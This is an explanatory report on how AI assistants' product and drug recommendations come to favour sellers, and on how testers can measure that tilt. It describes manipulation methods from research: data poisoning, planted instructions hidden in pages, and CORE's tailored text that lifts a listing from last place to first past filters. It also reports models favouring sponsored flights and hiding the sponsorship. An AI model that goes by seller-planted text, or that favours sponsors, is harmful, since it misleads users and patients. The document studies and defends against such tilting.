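# Commercial capture of AI recommendations and how to guard against it

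## How an assistant's recommendation comes to favour a seller

Commercial capture of AI recommendations means that an AI assistant's recommendations persistently favour a seller or the assistant's owner in ways the user's needs do not justify. An assistant here is an AI system that answers questions in ordinary language. Some are general, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others are specialised, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions for doctors and nurses. People ask assistants which running shoe to buy, which drug suits a case and which firm to hire, so the companies that sell these things have a reason to influence the answers.

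AI health advice already reaches a large audience. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34 percent use chatbots for health questions and 22 percent for information about treatments. Use among clinicians has grown steeply. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly US users of OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that about half of their 270 million questions concerned clinical decisions, most often treatment.

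### From the question to the answer

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant which blood-pressure drug a patient should start on. Several classes of drug work about equally well for many patients, and most of them include cheap generics, so the maker of a branded pill gains a good deal if the assistant names that pill first.

The assistant uses a language model to write its answers. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, calculating from the text so far which piece is likely to come next. Its developer trains it by running an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. People or other models then grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. The trained model can name a blood-pressure drug without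 looking anything up, because the drug names in the training text, and the praise or warnings that usually surrounded them, influenced those numbers.

One way a seller can influence an assistant's recommendations is by spreading favourable text wherever developers are likely to collect training data. The most hostile form of this practice is data poisoning, the placing of material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. The method is slow, because the text can affect only models trained after it appears. It is also hard to undo, because a developer who notices the bias has no single page to delete.

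Many assistants search for documents to use in their answers, a step called retrieval. The software turns the doctor's question into search queries, takes passages from the highest-ranked documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A general assistant searches the open web. OpenEvidence licenses content from medical journals such as *NEJM* and *JAMA*, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

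Web content can influence an answer once it is among the few passages an assistant retrieves, and its author needs no access to the model. Marketers call the legitimate form of this work generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or altering content so that assistants cite it or recommend what it describes. Illegitimate forms include planted instructions, which are text addressed to the model and hidden in a page or link. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A licensed library is harder to get into than the open web, but EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, a briefing for drug companies, advises them to secure visibility in the journals, trial registries and professional-society publications that feed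 clinical assistants.

The model receives the passages along with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the assistant. The operator may not be the company that trained the model, and users normally do not see these instructions. A hospital might instruct the assistant to prefer the drugs its pharmacy stocks, and a travel site might instruct it to favour airlines that pay commission. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the travel-site arrangement. They gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, with a system prompt that suggested favouring the sponsor but left the decision open. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

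So advertising and commissions can enter an answer through a sentence or two of plain English. Advertisements can also appear separately from the answer. OpenEvidence carries advertising from drug and device companies, and OpenAI has begun to carry advertising in ChatGPT. Even a clearly separate advertisement gives the assistant's owner a reason to care which answers please advertisers.

Some assistants also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to new ones. It may hold a note that this doctor's patients mostly pay for their own drugs, which improves the answer. But if an instruction to trust a certain manufacturer is planted in the memory, the software adds that to later conversations too. The model receives the question, system prompt, memory notes and retrieved passages as one long text. The doctor sees only a drug's name, some reasons and perhaps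 a few references, with no sign of which part of that text led to the choice.

A seller with some influence over the people who approve an assistant's updates can change its recommendations without a web page or an advertisement. An update is any change to the model, the system prompt, the list of sources, the rule that ranks them or the product feed (the file of goods and prices that sellers supply) that can alter recommendations. An employee who makes commission count in the ranking rule changes the answers for every user at once. Similarly, a guideline panel, a committee that recommends how doctors should treat a condition, can change prescribing across a country.

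### What a conflict of interest is

The vocabulary for such pressures comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a professional's primary interest, which the duties of the job determine, from secondary interests such as money. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on that work in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about the primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and the natural counterpart for an assistant is whatever the user came for, such as a drug that suits the patient or a shoe that fits and is fairly priced.

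Most secondary interests are legitimate. Companies have to earn money, and the committee objected only when that interest outweighs the primary interest in a decision. It did not consider money more corrupting than ambition or loyalty to friends. Rules focus on money because outsiders can see and count it.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced any decision, so identifying one does not accuse anybody. The study behind the OpenEvidence figures is an example. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary for doctors, adds that the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the company. Both the authors and the publisher therefore have conflicts of interest, but this is not evidence that anyone distorted the figures.

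People with a conflict of interest often reply that critics should judge their decisions and leave their finances alone. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that trying to would be intrusive. It added that patients are in no position to judge a prescription, and that experts who can may do so only after the harm is done. These arguments apply only partly to assistants. Nobody can ask a doctor to see the same patient a thousand times, with and without a sponsor's lunch, but a tester can put the same question to an assistant a thousand times with a suspected influence and without it. Outsiders can therefore judge an operator by its assistant's answers, at least where the tester can switch the influence on and off.

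Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, measures severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood grows with the size of the payment relative to the recipient's budget, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions. OpenEvidence ranks high on several of these counts, since drug and device advertising pays for its free core product and its answers reach hundreds of thousands of clinicians. But its users are professionals who can look up the articles it cites, and these factors don't show whether an advertiser has ever influenced an answer.

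### What counts as commercial capture

A conflict of interest creates a risk of commercial capture, but either can occur without the other. An operator with many advertising contracts may still provide honest answers. An assistant that carries no advertising can be captured through the web pages it retrieves, even though its owner isn't paid and doesn't know it is happening.

The definition of capture depends only on a recommendation's effect. If a model favours a famous shoe merely because the name appears so often in its training data, and runners would do better with another, the bias counts as capture even though nobody planned it. This is broader than the usual meaning of "capture", but whoever has to protect the runners needs to correct the bias whether or not it was intended.

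Several practices resemble capture but fall outside it. A drug maker that publishes accurate dosing information, leading an assistant to recommend the drug to the patients it suits, is marketing honestly, and users are better off. An assistant may also simply make mistakes, such as recommending a shoe that went out of production years ago or getting a dose wrong, but these mistakes don't consistently favour the same beneficiary as capture does. A well-known brand may come up often because it is good. An operator may also openly sell its own goods, since a visitor who asks the assistant on a shoe company's website for advice expects to hear about that company's shoes. This does not excuse the operator if it presents the assistant as neutral, or if the assistant hides a flaw in the product. Wu and colleagues list hiding a flaw as another conflict between user and company.

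A harder case is a drug that is the best choice for the patient and whose maker also advertises on the assistant. The operator has a conflict of interest, but the recommendation is sound. If the assistant would recommend the drug just as often without the advertising money, the payment has not influenced the recommendation. Thompson accepts some conflicts in medicine on similar grounds, for instance where a valid trial of a new treatment may need the help of the scientist who holds the patent. A problem arises if a better drug becomes available and the assistant keeps recommending the old one.

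Suppose two drugs are equally good and equally cheap, and money decides which one the assistant names. This is a mild form of capture. No patient is worse off, and one could fairly say that a tie has to be broken somehow, but over thousands of answers the assistant favours the company that pays, and nothing in the patients' needs accounts for it. One practical reason to be this strict is that true ties are hard to recognise. The Institute of Medicine's committee observed that many clinical decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons for several choices. An operator with money at stake will tend to find ties where others would see a difference. The assistant also doesn't need to break a true tie, because it can correctly tell the doctor that either drug is suitable.

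The last case is a product page on which every sentence is true. It says that the drug lowers blood pressure but omits that a generic does the same for a fraction of the price. On its own, the page is ordinary marketing. Capture begins if the assistant repeats the page's slant in its answers, so that patients keep getting the branded drug when a fuller set of sources would have led it to recommend the generic. The same page may do no harm if the assistant presents an independent comparison alongside it. Checking the page's accuracy will therefore not reveal capture, which depends on what else the assistant retrieves.

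### Why one answer matters more than a page of links

Sellers have long competed for places in search results, which are far from neutral. But a page of links shows readers several sellers and opinions side by side and leaves some of the comparing to them. An assistant often does the comparing itself and gives one recommendation or a short ranked list.

References under an answer help less than they could because few people open them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits, though most summaries cited at least three sources. Searches that produce a summary differ from those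 that don't, so the summary explains only part of the gap between 8 and 15 percent. The 1 percent figure is more telling because it doesn't depend on that comparison. The study covered search summaries, not conversations with a chatbot.

Doctors may also miss a tilt towards a seller, because many of their questions fall outside their own field. Nonalgorithmic reports that the share of such questions in the OpenEvidence study ranged from 35 to 88 percent, depending on the specialty. In a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, cited in EMARKETER's briefing, respondents named comparing drugs within the same category among their main uses of AI. Twelve percent said AI influences their clinical decisions significantly, and another 61 percent said it does so to some degree.

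People who use chatbots for health seem to trust them more than shoppers trust AI shopping assistants. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47 percent of those who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent call it unhelpful. In an earlier Pew poll covered by Healthcare Dive, 23 percent of users rated the information as not too accurate or not at all accurate, and frequent users were much more confident in it than occasional ones. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most shoppers check a recommendation before they buy, especially when the purchase is expensive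 or concerns their health. These checks protect a shopper only if they lead to a source that the seller has not also influenced. Rejecting a product does not mean the shopper has noticed any bias. A runner may turn down a shoe because of its colour, and the next suggestion may come from the same skewed list.

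## Testing whether recommendations are tilted

A runner who asks an assistant about shoes, or a doctor who asks about drugs, cannot tell from a single answer whether money influenced it. The same model may also name different products when asked the same question twice, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A tilt shows up only in how often an assistant recommends something, so a tester needs many answers and something to compare them with.

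### The paired test

The basic tool is the paired test, in which testers ask an assistant the same questions with and without a suspected influence. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether drug advertisements in an assistant's input change its advice. Its staff first write short patient histories like the ones its doctors ask about. They include many cases in which several drugs would be suitable, because advertisements could most easily change the choice there. They then have the assistant pick one of four named drugs, which makes the results easy to count. Free-text answers are closer to real use, but someone has to judge which drug the assistant recommended in each one.

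The staff make two versions of every question, changing only the advertisement and keeping the patient, the order of the options, the system prompt and the model's settings the same. If the order of the drugs also changed, the staff couldn't tell whether the advertisement or the new order had changed the answer. A stricter design adds a third version that replaces the advertisement with a neutral paragraph about the same drug, because merely mentioning a drug's name may make a model more likely to repeat it.

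Next they put each version to the assistant many times, preferably alternating between the two in one session. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured changes in models' general behaviour, not their product recommendations, but the same practical problems arise. Its readings of one unaltered model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A tester who collects the answers without advertising on Monday and the rest on Friday could mistake such a difference for the effect of the advertisement.

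The test should also randomize which seller benefits. If every advertisement promotes the same drug, the result may depend on how famous that drug is or how well it suits the patients in the test. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, the sponsoring airlines were chosen at random, so a model's tendency to favor one airline would not be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship.

What remains is counting. Call the share of answers that recommend the promoted drug p₁ when the advertisement is there and p₀ when it is not. The shift is the difference between them:

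shift = p₁ − p₀

Two batches of answers from an unchanged assistant will rarely match exactly, so the shift needs a standard error, which is roughly how far a measured difference tends to land from the true one. With n₁ independent answers in the first batch and n₀ in the second, it is:

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

Suppose the assistant picks the drug in 47 of 100 answers with the advertisement and 35 of 100 without it. The shift is 12 points, and its standard error is 6.9 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 26 points, which includes zero, so the hospital can't yet rule out chance.

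Because both versions use the same questions, the staff can get a more precise estimate by working out the difference for each question and averaging those differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends. A drug may be the obvious choice for one patient and an unlikely one for another, and that variation adds noise to a comparison of two overall averages. Subtracting within each question removes much of that noise. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

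### The Mount Sinai experiment on drug advertising

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, ran a paired test of this kind on 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 as *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and each model received them either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient details and treatment choices stayed the same. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* that the model in the main experiment had to choose one of four drugs, and that the advertisement described its product without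 asking the model to recommend it.

The team analysed 258,559 responses. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 percent of responses with the advertisement and 35 percent without it. Jeannot reports the difference as 12.7 points, presumably from unrounded rates. In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

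The average combines very different results for different developers. Jeannot reports shifts of more than 20 points for all three of Google's Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. Because susceptibility to an advertisement varies between models, a buyer has reason to test the particular model on offer. These were the versions available in February 2026, and an update could make a model more or less susceptible.

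In a subset of free-text responses, only 29.9 percent told the reader that an advertisement was present, ranging from 5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are a poor guide to whether the advertisement worked, since Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models with no clear shift in recommendations. Responses that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4 percent for other responses. Some of that gap would arise anyway, because anyone who picks a drug will list its merits. The evidence that the advertisement caused the choice comes from comparing responses to the same case with and without it.

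The experiment placed one advertisement directly in the model's input and asked one question per conversation, which limits how far its results apply. It did not measure whether recommendations shift when an operator shows an advertisement on the user's screen without passing it to the model. The team also did not test specialised medical assistants such as OpenEvidence, or track what happened to prescriptions, costs or patients. Shryock reports that the US National Institutes of Health supported the study, but Jeannot writes that it had no funding. Jeannot adds that the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

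### Why correct answers can still be tilted

The advertisements shifted the models' choices among acceptable drugs without causing breaches of clinical guidelines, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) also stressed. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it means that the usual way of evaluating a medical assistant would have missed the effect.

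Such an evaluation marks each answer as consistent with clinical guidance or not. Suppose four drugs are equally suitable for a patient, and an assistant names each of them a quarter of the time. An advertisement then raises one drug to 70 percent and lowers the others to 10 percent each. The assistant scores 100 percent before and after, because every answer is still acceptable. A doctor reviewing the answers one by one would find nothing to correct. The models' stated confidence would not reveal the shift either, because it did not change in the Mount Sinai experiment.

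Many clinical decisions are close calls of this kind, and money can influence them without producing an error. A better evaluation therefore records which option the assistant chose as well as whether it was acceptable. Omar and colleagues advise developers and health systems to run the comparison themselves, with and without promotional material.

### How many answers a test needs

A tester who wants to catch a shift has to decide beforehand how small a shift matters. The usual convention accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and demands 80 percent power, meaning that a true shift of the chosen size will show up in four tests out of five. For independent answers that either recommend the drug or don't, Miller's planning formula comes down to this number of answers in each arm (that is, with the influence and again without it):

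n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a rise from 35 to 47.6 percent, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.477 and the squared shift is 0.0159, which gives about 236 answers per arm. For a rise from 35 to 38 percent, the sum in brackets hardly changes, but the squared shift falls to 0.0009, so the test needs about 4,000 answers per arm. Halving the shift quadruples the number of answers needed. Small shifts may still be worth finding, because if an assistant answers a million questions about a condition, a three-point shift changes 30,000 recommendations.

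These figures hold only for independent answers, and repeated answers to the same case are not independent. Suppose a tester puts ten cases to an assistant a hundred times each, and the assistant always gives the same answer to the same case. The 1,000 answers give the tester no more information than ten would. Real assistants vary their answers more than this, but much of what determines an answer, such as the patient's kidney function or the drugs on offer, is the same in every repeat.

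Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions somebody might ask. Some of the uncertainty in the result then comes from random variation in the model's answers to the same question, and asking each question more times reduces it. The rest comes from which questions the tester happened to write, and only adding more questions reduces that. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison using 198 questions can detect differences as small as about 13 points with one answer per question, or about 7.5 points with ten. On the same assumptions, unlimited answers would lower that only to about 6.6 points.

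The Mount Sinai study is an example of this danger. If half of its 258,559 responses came with an advertisement, and all were independent, the margin of error on the shift would be about 0.4 points. But the responses came from only 33 cases. If the shift varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible when a few cases go from 0 to 100 percent and others barely change, the margin of error for cases in general would be about 10 points. A shift of 12.7 points would still be distinguishable from zero, but the shift in another 33 cases would probably differ. The large number of responses gives a precise estimate of what those models did on those cases, but a much less precise estimate of what they would do on others.

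Several phrasings of one question still count as one question. Kaplan used six phrasings of each of 30 questions and counted them as 30 units rather than 180. With that design, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the same kind of answer 95 percent of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. *evalci* (2026), a free programming library for comparing models, calculates standard errors that account for grouped answers and estimates how many questions a test will need.

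The test should use the settings that real users get, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Lowering the temperature would remove noise, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. At the lowest setting, a model that would have named one of two drugs in 51 percent of answers names it every time, so a tiny influence can look like a complete reversal.

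### What an untilted answer would look like

A paired test detects only influences that the tester can add or remove, so it misses a tilt that is already in the model. If an assistant recommends a famous shoe in 80 percent of answers with or without a sponsor's message, the test shows no shift, even if the shoe is the best choice for only 20 percent of runners. A high starting rate also makes an influence harder to detect, because a shoe that is already recommended in 95 percent of answers can gain at most five percentage points.

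The Mount Sinai experiment has this gap too. Without any advertisement, the models chose the drug in question 35 percent of the time, while random choice among four would give 25 percent. Perhaps those drugs suited the patients better than the alternatives, or the models had picked up a preference for them from years of marketing in their training text. The paired comparison cannot separate these explanations. To do that, a tester needs an independent standard for what the assistant should have recommended.

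Blinded expert ranking comes closest to testing for capture as defined, because it compares the assistant's choices with what the user needs. Specialists rank the options for each case without knowing what the assistant chose or which seller is under suspicion. Where possible, they see properties and prices without brand names. If ten experts split evenly between two drugs and the assistant names one of them 95 percent of the time, the assistant has a preference that the experts as a group do not share, even though each answer is defensible. This method is expensive, some experts will have taken money from the makers, and a cardiologist can usually recognise a drug from its description.

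Swapping or removing brand names takes much less effort. The tester exchanges the names in two product descriptions and changes nothing else. If the recommendation follows the name, the name is influencing it. This lets a paired test measure a tilt inside the model by treating the brand as the influence. Swapping names works well for products that are identical in substance, such as two versions of a drug with the same active ingredient. The method is less reliable where a name carries real information. A shoe company's record on durability may be a good reason to prefer its shoes, and an unknown name may deserve some suspicion. It also depends on the model taking the altered description at face value, but the model may recognise the original product from the details.

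Price and quality data reveal a tilt most clearly when one option is worse in every respect that matters. An assistant that repeatedly recommends a more expensive product with no advantage has a tilt, whatever the cause. Most choices involve a trade-off, though, and cost alone can mislead. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' choices. The difference benefits whoever sells the tests, but it could come from caution that favours no particular seller, and the physicians may have ordered too little in some cases.

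Each drug brand's share of real prescriptions is easy to obtain and reflects millions of decisions. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes an Osaka study in which five models' choices of drug brand often differed from what doctors prescribe. Such a difference is a good reason to look closer but weak proof of a tilt, because prescribing reflects habit, insurers' lists and the mix of patients, and it lags behind new evidence. It also reflects decades of marketing to doctors, so an assistant that matched it perfectly could be reproducing an old tilt.

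Agreement between several assistants is not evidence that their recommendations are fair, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share a preference for the same famous name. For someone with a modest budget, the best starting point is probably pairs of products with the same substance and different prices, where name swaps and price data together leave little room for dispute. Experts can then spend their time on the cases that are harder to judge.

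### Measurements that fail without warning

Even a well-designed test can produce badly wrong results. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment from its written description. Like many such tests, it used a second model as a judge to label what each reply recommended. Three faults in the rebuilt version each moved a result by tens of percentage points.

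The first fault was a limit of 64 tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, on the judge's output. This judge reasoned before answering, used all 64 tokens on its reasoning and returned a blank. The program recorded the blanks as "unclear", so it measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65 percent. In another fault, several of the tested models put their replies in a data field meant for reasoning and left the usual field empty. The program stored these replies as empty and never passed them to the judge, so the models seemed to mention sponsored flights less often than they did.

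The remaining fault made the models appear to conceal sponsorship less often than they did. The judge could see their private reasoning as well as their replies. That reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study. The fix was to remove the reasoning from the text given to the judge.

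Maier and colleagues found these faults by asking why their numbers disagreed with published ones. Someone testing a new assistant has no published numbers to compare against. Counting the blank and "unclear" labels would expose the first two faults, and checking the judge's labels by hand against a few dozen replies should expose the other.

A working judge can still introduce error. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judging models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 percent depending on the judge. They reported no run without the sponsorship instruction, so these figures don't show how much the instruction changed the rate. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less in a before-and-after comparison, because they cancel as long as they are the same on both sides. That is right, but the biases can differ between the two sides. The phrase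 that caused the judge's mistake about disclosure came from the sponsorship instruction, so the mistake would not occur in a run without that instruction and would not cancel out. Testers should therefore give the judge only the final reply, with no sign of which version of the question produced it.

Kaplan describes two checks that a tester can use. In a null test, the tester compares two batches of answers from the same assistant under the same conditions. The difference should be near zero, though about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance. In Kaplan's tests of self-interested behaviour, 2 of 40 did. For the other check, a known dose, Kaplan trained models on medical advice in which a fixed share of the answers was subtly harmful, and looked at whether the measured change grew as the share rose. To apply this to recommendations, a tester could tell the assistant in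 its system prompt to favour one drug in a fixed share of cases, and if the test cannot detect that bias, its other results mean little.

A test result may also not hold if step-by-step reasoning is later switched on or off, and operators do switch it off to save time and money. With reasoning on, a model that Kaplan trained on three-quarters harmful advice looked no different from one trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave the desirable answer 30 points less often. Kaplan studied small models and not product choice, so the effect on recommendations may differ. A model may also behave better when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign of this but could not rule it out, which is one more reason to write questions the way real users do.

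Testing many products produces false alarms. A tester who runs independent tests on 12 unaffected brands at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one apparent tilt. *evalci* includes standard corrections and applies them to every comparison so that nobody can report only the striking ones.

Failing to find a shift does not prove that none exists. Kaplan reports how large an undetected change could be, using the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90 percent confidence interval. Suppose a test measures a shift of 1 point with a standard error of 2 points. The interval extends from about −2.3 to 4.3, so any shift is probably smaller than 4.3 points in either direction. An operator that claims advertising has "no effect" on its assistant's answers should be able to report this upper limit.

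## Web content written to win AI recommendations

A web page wins its seller a recommendation only if the assistant retrieves the page and the model finds its claims credible and prefers the product to the others it has read about. Most experiments skip retrieval by giving the model a page directly and recording what it recommends. They show how text sways a model, but they don't reliably show how often sellers succeed.

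Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named generative engine optimization in a 2023 paper, which studied how rewriting a web page changes how prominently AI search engines feature it. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports that the best results raised visibility by up to 40 percent. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that this visibility score combined word count, citation position and quality ratings from GPT-3.5. A page can score well on such a measure without generating any sales.

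### What a better-written listing gains

Bagga and colleagues studied shopping because assistants often answer shoppers with a ranked list, and a product's place in a list is easy to measure. They took requests for durable goods from a Reddit forum and had language models rephrase them as questions to a shopping assistant. This produced 13,746 questions, each paired with ten Amazon listings. One model ranked the ten listings, another rewrote one chosen at random, and the first model ranked them again. The rewriting model was not given the shopper's question, since a real seller wouldn't know it. The score was the number of places the rewritten listing rose, averaged over 2,000 test questions and reported for five ranking models.

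The simplest method is to ask a chatbot, in one sentence, for a description that will rank higher. Listings rose by a little under 0.6 places on average when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the descriptions, but fell by about 0.4 when GPT-4o-mini did. The team also gave GPT-4.1 fifteen specific marketing styles to follow, and only four matched or beat the plain request. Copy written like an advertisement lowered a listing by 1.8 places on average. Turning the description into a short story, which the team included because they expected it to fail, lowered it by more than four.

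The team then had a model repeatedly revise the fifteen instructions based on the rankings they produced. The revised versions became similar, calling for concrete attributes, the words buyers use and text that is easy to scan, and they kept the rule against changing facts. Most scores improved, but the best revised instruction still gained only about 0.3 places, less than the one-sentence request to GPT-5 did. Volunteers compared 100 of the rewrites with the original listings and rated the rewrites' faithfulness at 91 out of 100.

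As a simple defence, Bagga and colleagues also instructed the ranking models to mark down manipulative descriptions and list any that looked questionable. They tried fourteen manipulative styles against this defence, including invented reviews, fake awards and hidden commands. The styles the models flagged most often also ranked worst. GPT-5 and Claude caught most of the manipulation, while DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini let more through.

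The team next optimized some of these attacks so that the listings they produced would rank well and escape flagging, which turned the attacks into requests for careful, neutral prose. One attack originally demanded extreme superlatives. The models flagged every listing it produced, and GPT-5 ranked those listings 4.1 places lower than the originals. After optimization, the models flagged fewer than 8 percent of its listings, and GPT-5 ranked the listings about half a place higher than the originals.

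Bagga and colleagues conclude that, under this defence, sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulating the model. The trend behind this encouraging conclusion comes from comparing attacks that all faced the same defence, so it can't show how much protection the defence added. A low flag rate also means only that a text does not look manipulative. A model given only the listing can't tell whether a soberly worded claim is true.

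### From last place to first

The effects are far larger when the seller can tailor the text to one question and one set of competitors. For *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), Jin, Zeng and colleagues collected Amazon search results for 3,000 products in 15 categories and gave them, in lists of ten, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without added text, the models largely kept the order they received, and the last product never reached the top five. The team's method, CORE, adds text to the last product's listing. With the most effective kind of text, that product came first in 80.3 percent of trials and made the top three in 86.6 percent.

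CORE starts with the ranking the seller wants and has a model write a justification for it. CORE adds this text to the listing, and the target model ranks the products again. If the new ranking is not close enough to the desired one, CORE revises the text and makes another attempt. In one version the added text reads like a shopper reasoning through the alternatives, and in another like a customer looking back on a purchase.

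A third version adds strings of characters calculated using a smaller model. These work less well, and a simple filter can catch them because they don't read as language. Ordinary listings have a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of about 30, while the strings score between 1,000 and 2,000. The review-like text scores close to an ordinary listing, so the same filter would miss it.

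Several differences help explain why Jin and colleagues achieved a jump from last to first while the gains in E-GEO were half a place. They knew the question, the nine competitors and the model they were writing for, and they could keep trying. They also started at the bottom of the list, where there is most room to rise, and allowed themselves to invent a customer's experience. A real seller can copy part of this by trying likely questions on a public assistant, but can't know which competing pages the assistant will retrieve for the next shopper.

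### Where useful optimization ends

Both teams describe their work as GEO, so an operator can't tell from the name which pages to worry about. A better test is whether the assistant would still recommend the product if it knew what the page leaves out or gets wrong. A toaster listing that gives the slot width, wattage and price passes, because these facts help the assistant match toasters to kitchens and competing sellers can supply the same ones. A listing with invented test results fails, because the recommendation depends on the results going unchecked.

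Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this test in *SafeGEO*. They wrote 600 shopping requests with checkable requirements, 100 each for baby monitors, office chairs, air purifiers and three other product types. ChatGPT's shopping research tool supplied the candidate products and the pages about them. GPT-5.5 then separated each shopper's firm requirements from preferences and checked every product against both. People audited a sample of 60 cases. For each request, the team chose three products that were not the best answer. They rewrote one seller-controlled source about one of these products at a time and left all the other sources truthful.

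The rewrites manipulated the model in three ways:

- Some changed the substance, by claiming that the product met a requirement it did not meet, leaving out a decisive flaw or piling on irrelevant praise.
- Some changed the apparent support, for instance by dressing up a seller's page as an independent buying guide.
- Some were aimed at the model itself, either by making the product unduly prominent or by adding instructions for AI systems to follow.

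The team combined these into 22 variants, eight of which imitate documents a seller might plausibly publish. The table shows the share of cases in which the model's top recommendation broke at least one of the shopper's firm requirements, averaged over those eight.

| Model | Truthful rewrite | Manipulated rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 41.1% | 90.7% |
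| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The truthful rewrite had the same ten-line layout as the manipulated versions but kept the product's limitation. The unsuitable product reached Gemma's top three in 3.4 percent of cases with this rewrite, 3.2 percent with the original source, and 79.6 percent with a manipulated source. Formatting alone made almost no difference for a product that didn't suit the shopper, which supports judging a page by whether it is true and complete, not by whether the seller has optimized it.

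A comparison note that left out the product's flaw and added evidence-like language did the most damage with Gemma, whose top recommendation then broke a requirement in 80 percent of cases. The shopper-like reasoning in CORE is a borderline case. Each sentence may be defensible, but the software wrote the argument to fit a ranking chosen beforehand and could have written one for any of the other nine products. An assistant can safely treat such text as a seller's pitch, but not as a neutral comparison.

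In many of Wen and colleagues' cases, the model overlooked contrary evidence in its other sources. When a manipulated source changed the evidence Gemma cited, Gemma missed the product's flaw in 54.1 percent of responses, compared with 6.7 percent when the cited evidence stayed the same. Even when Gemma identified the flaw, it ranked the product in the top three more than half the time.

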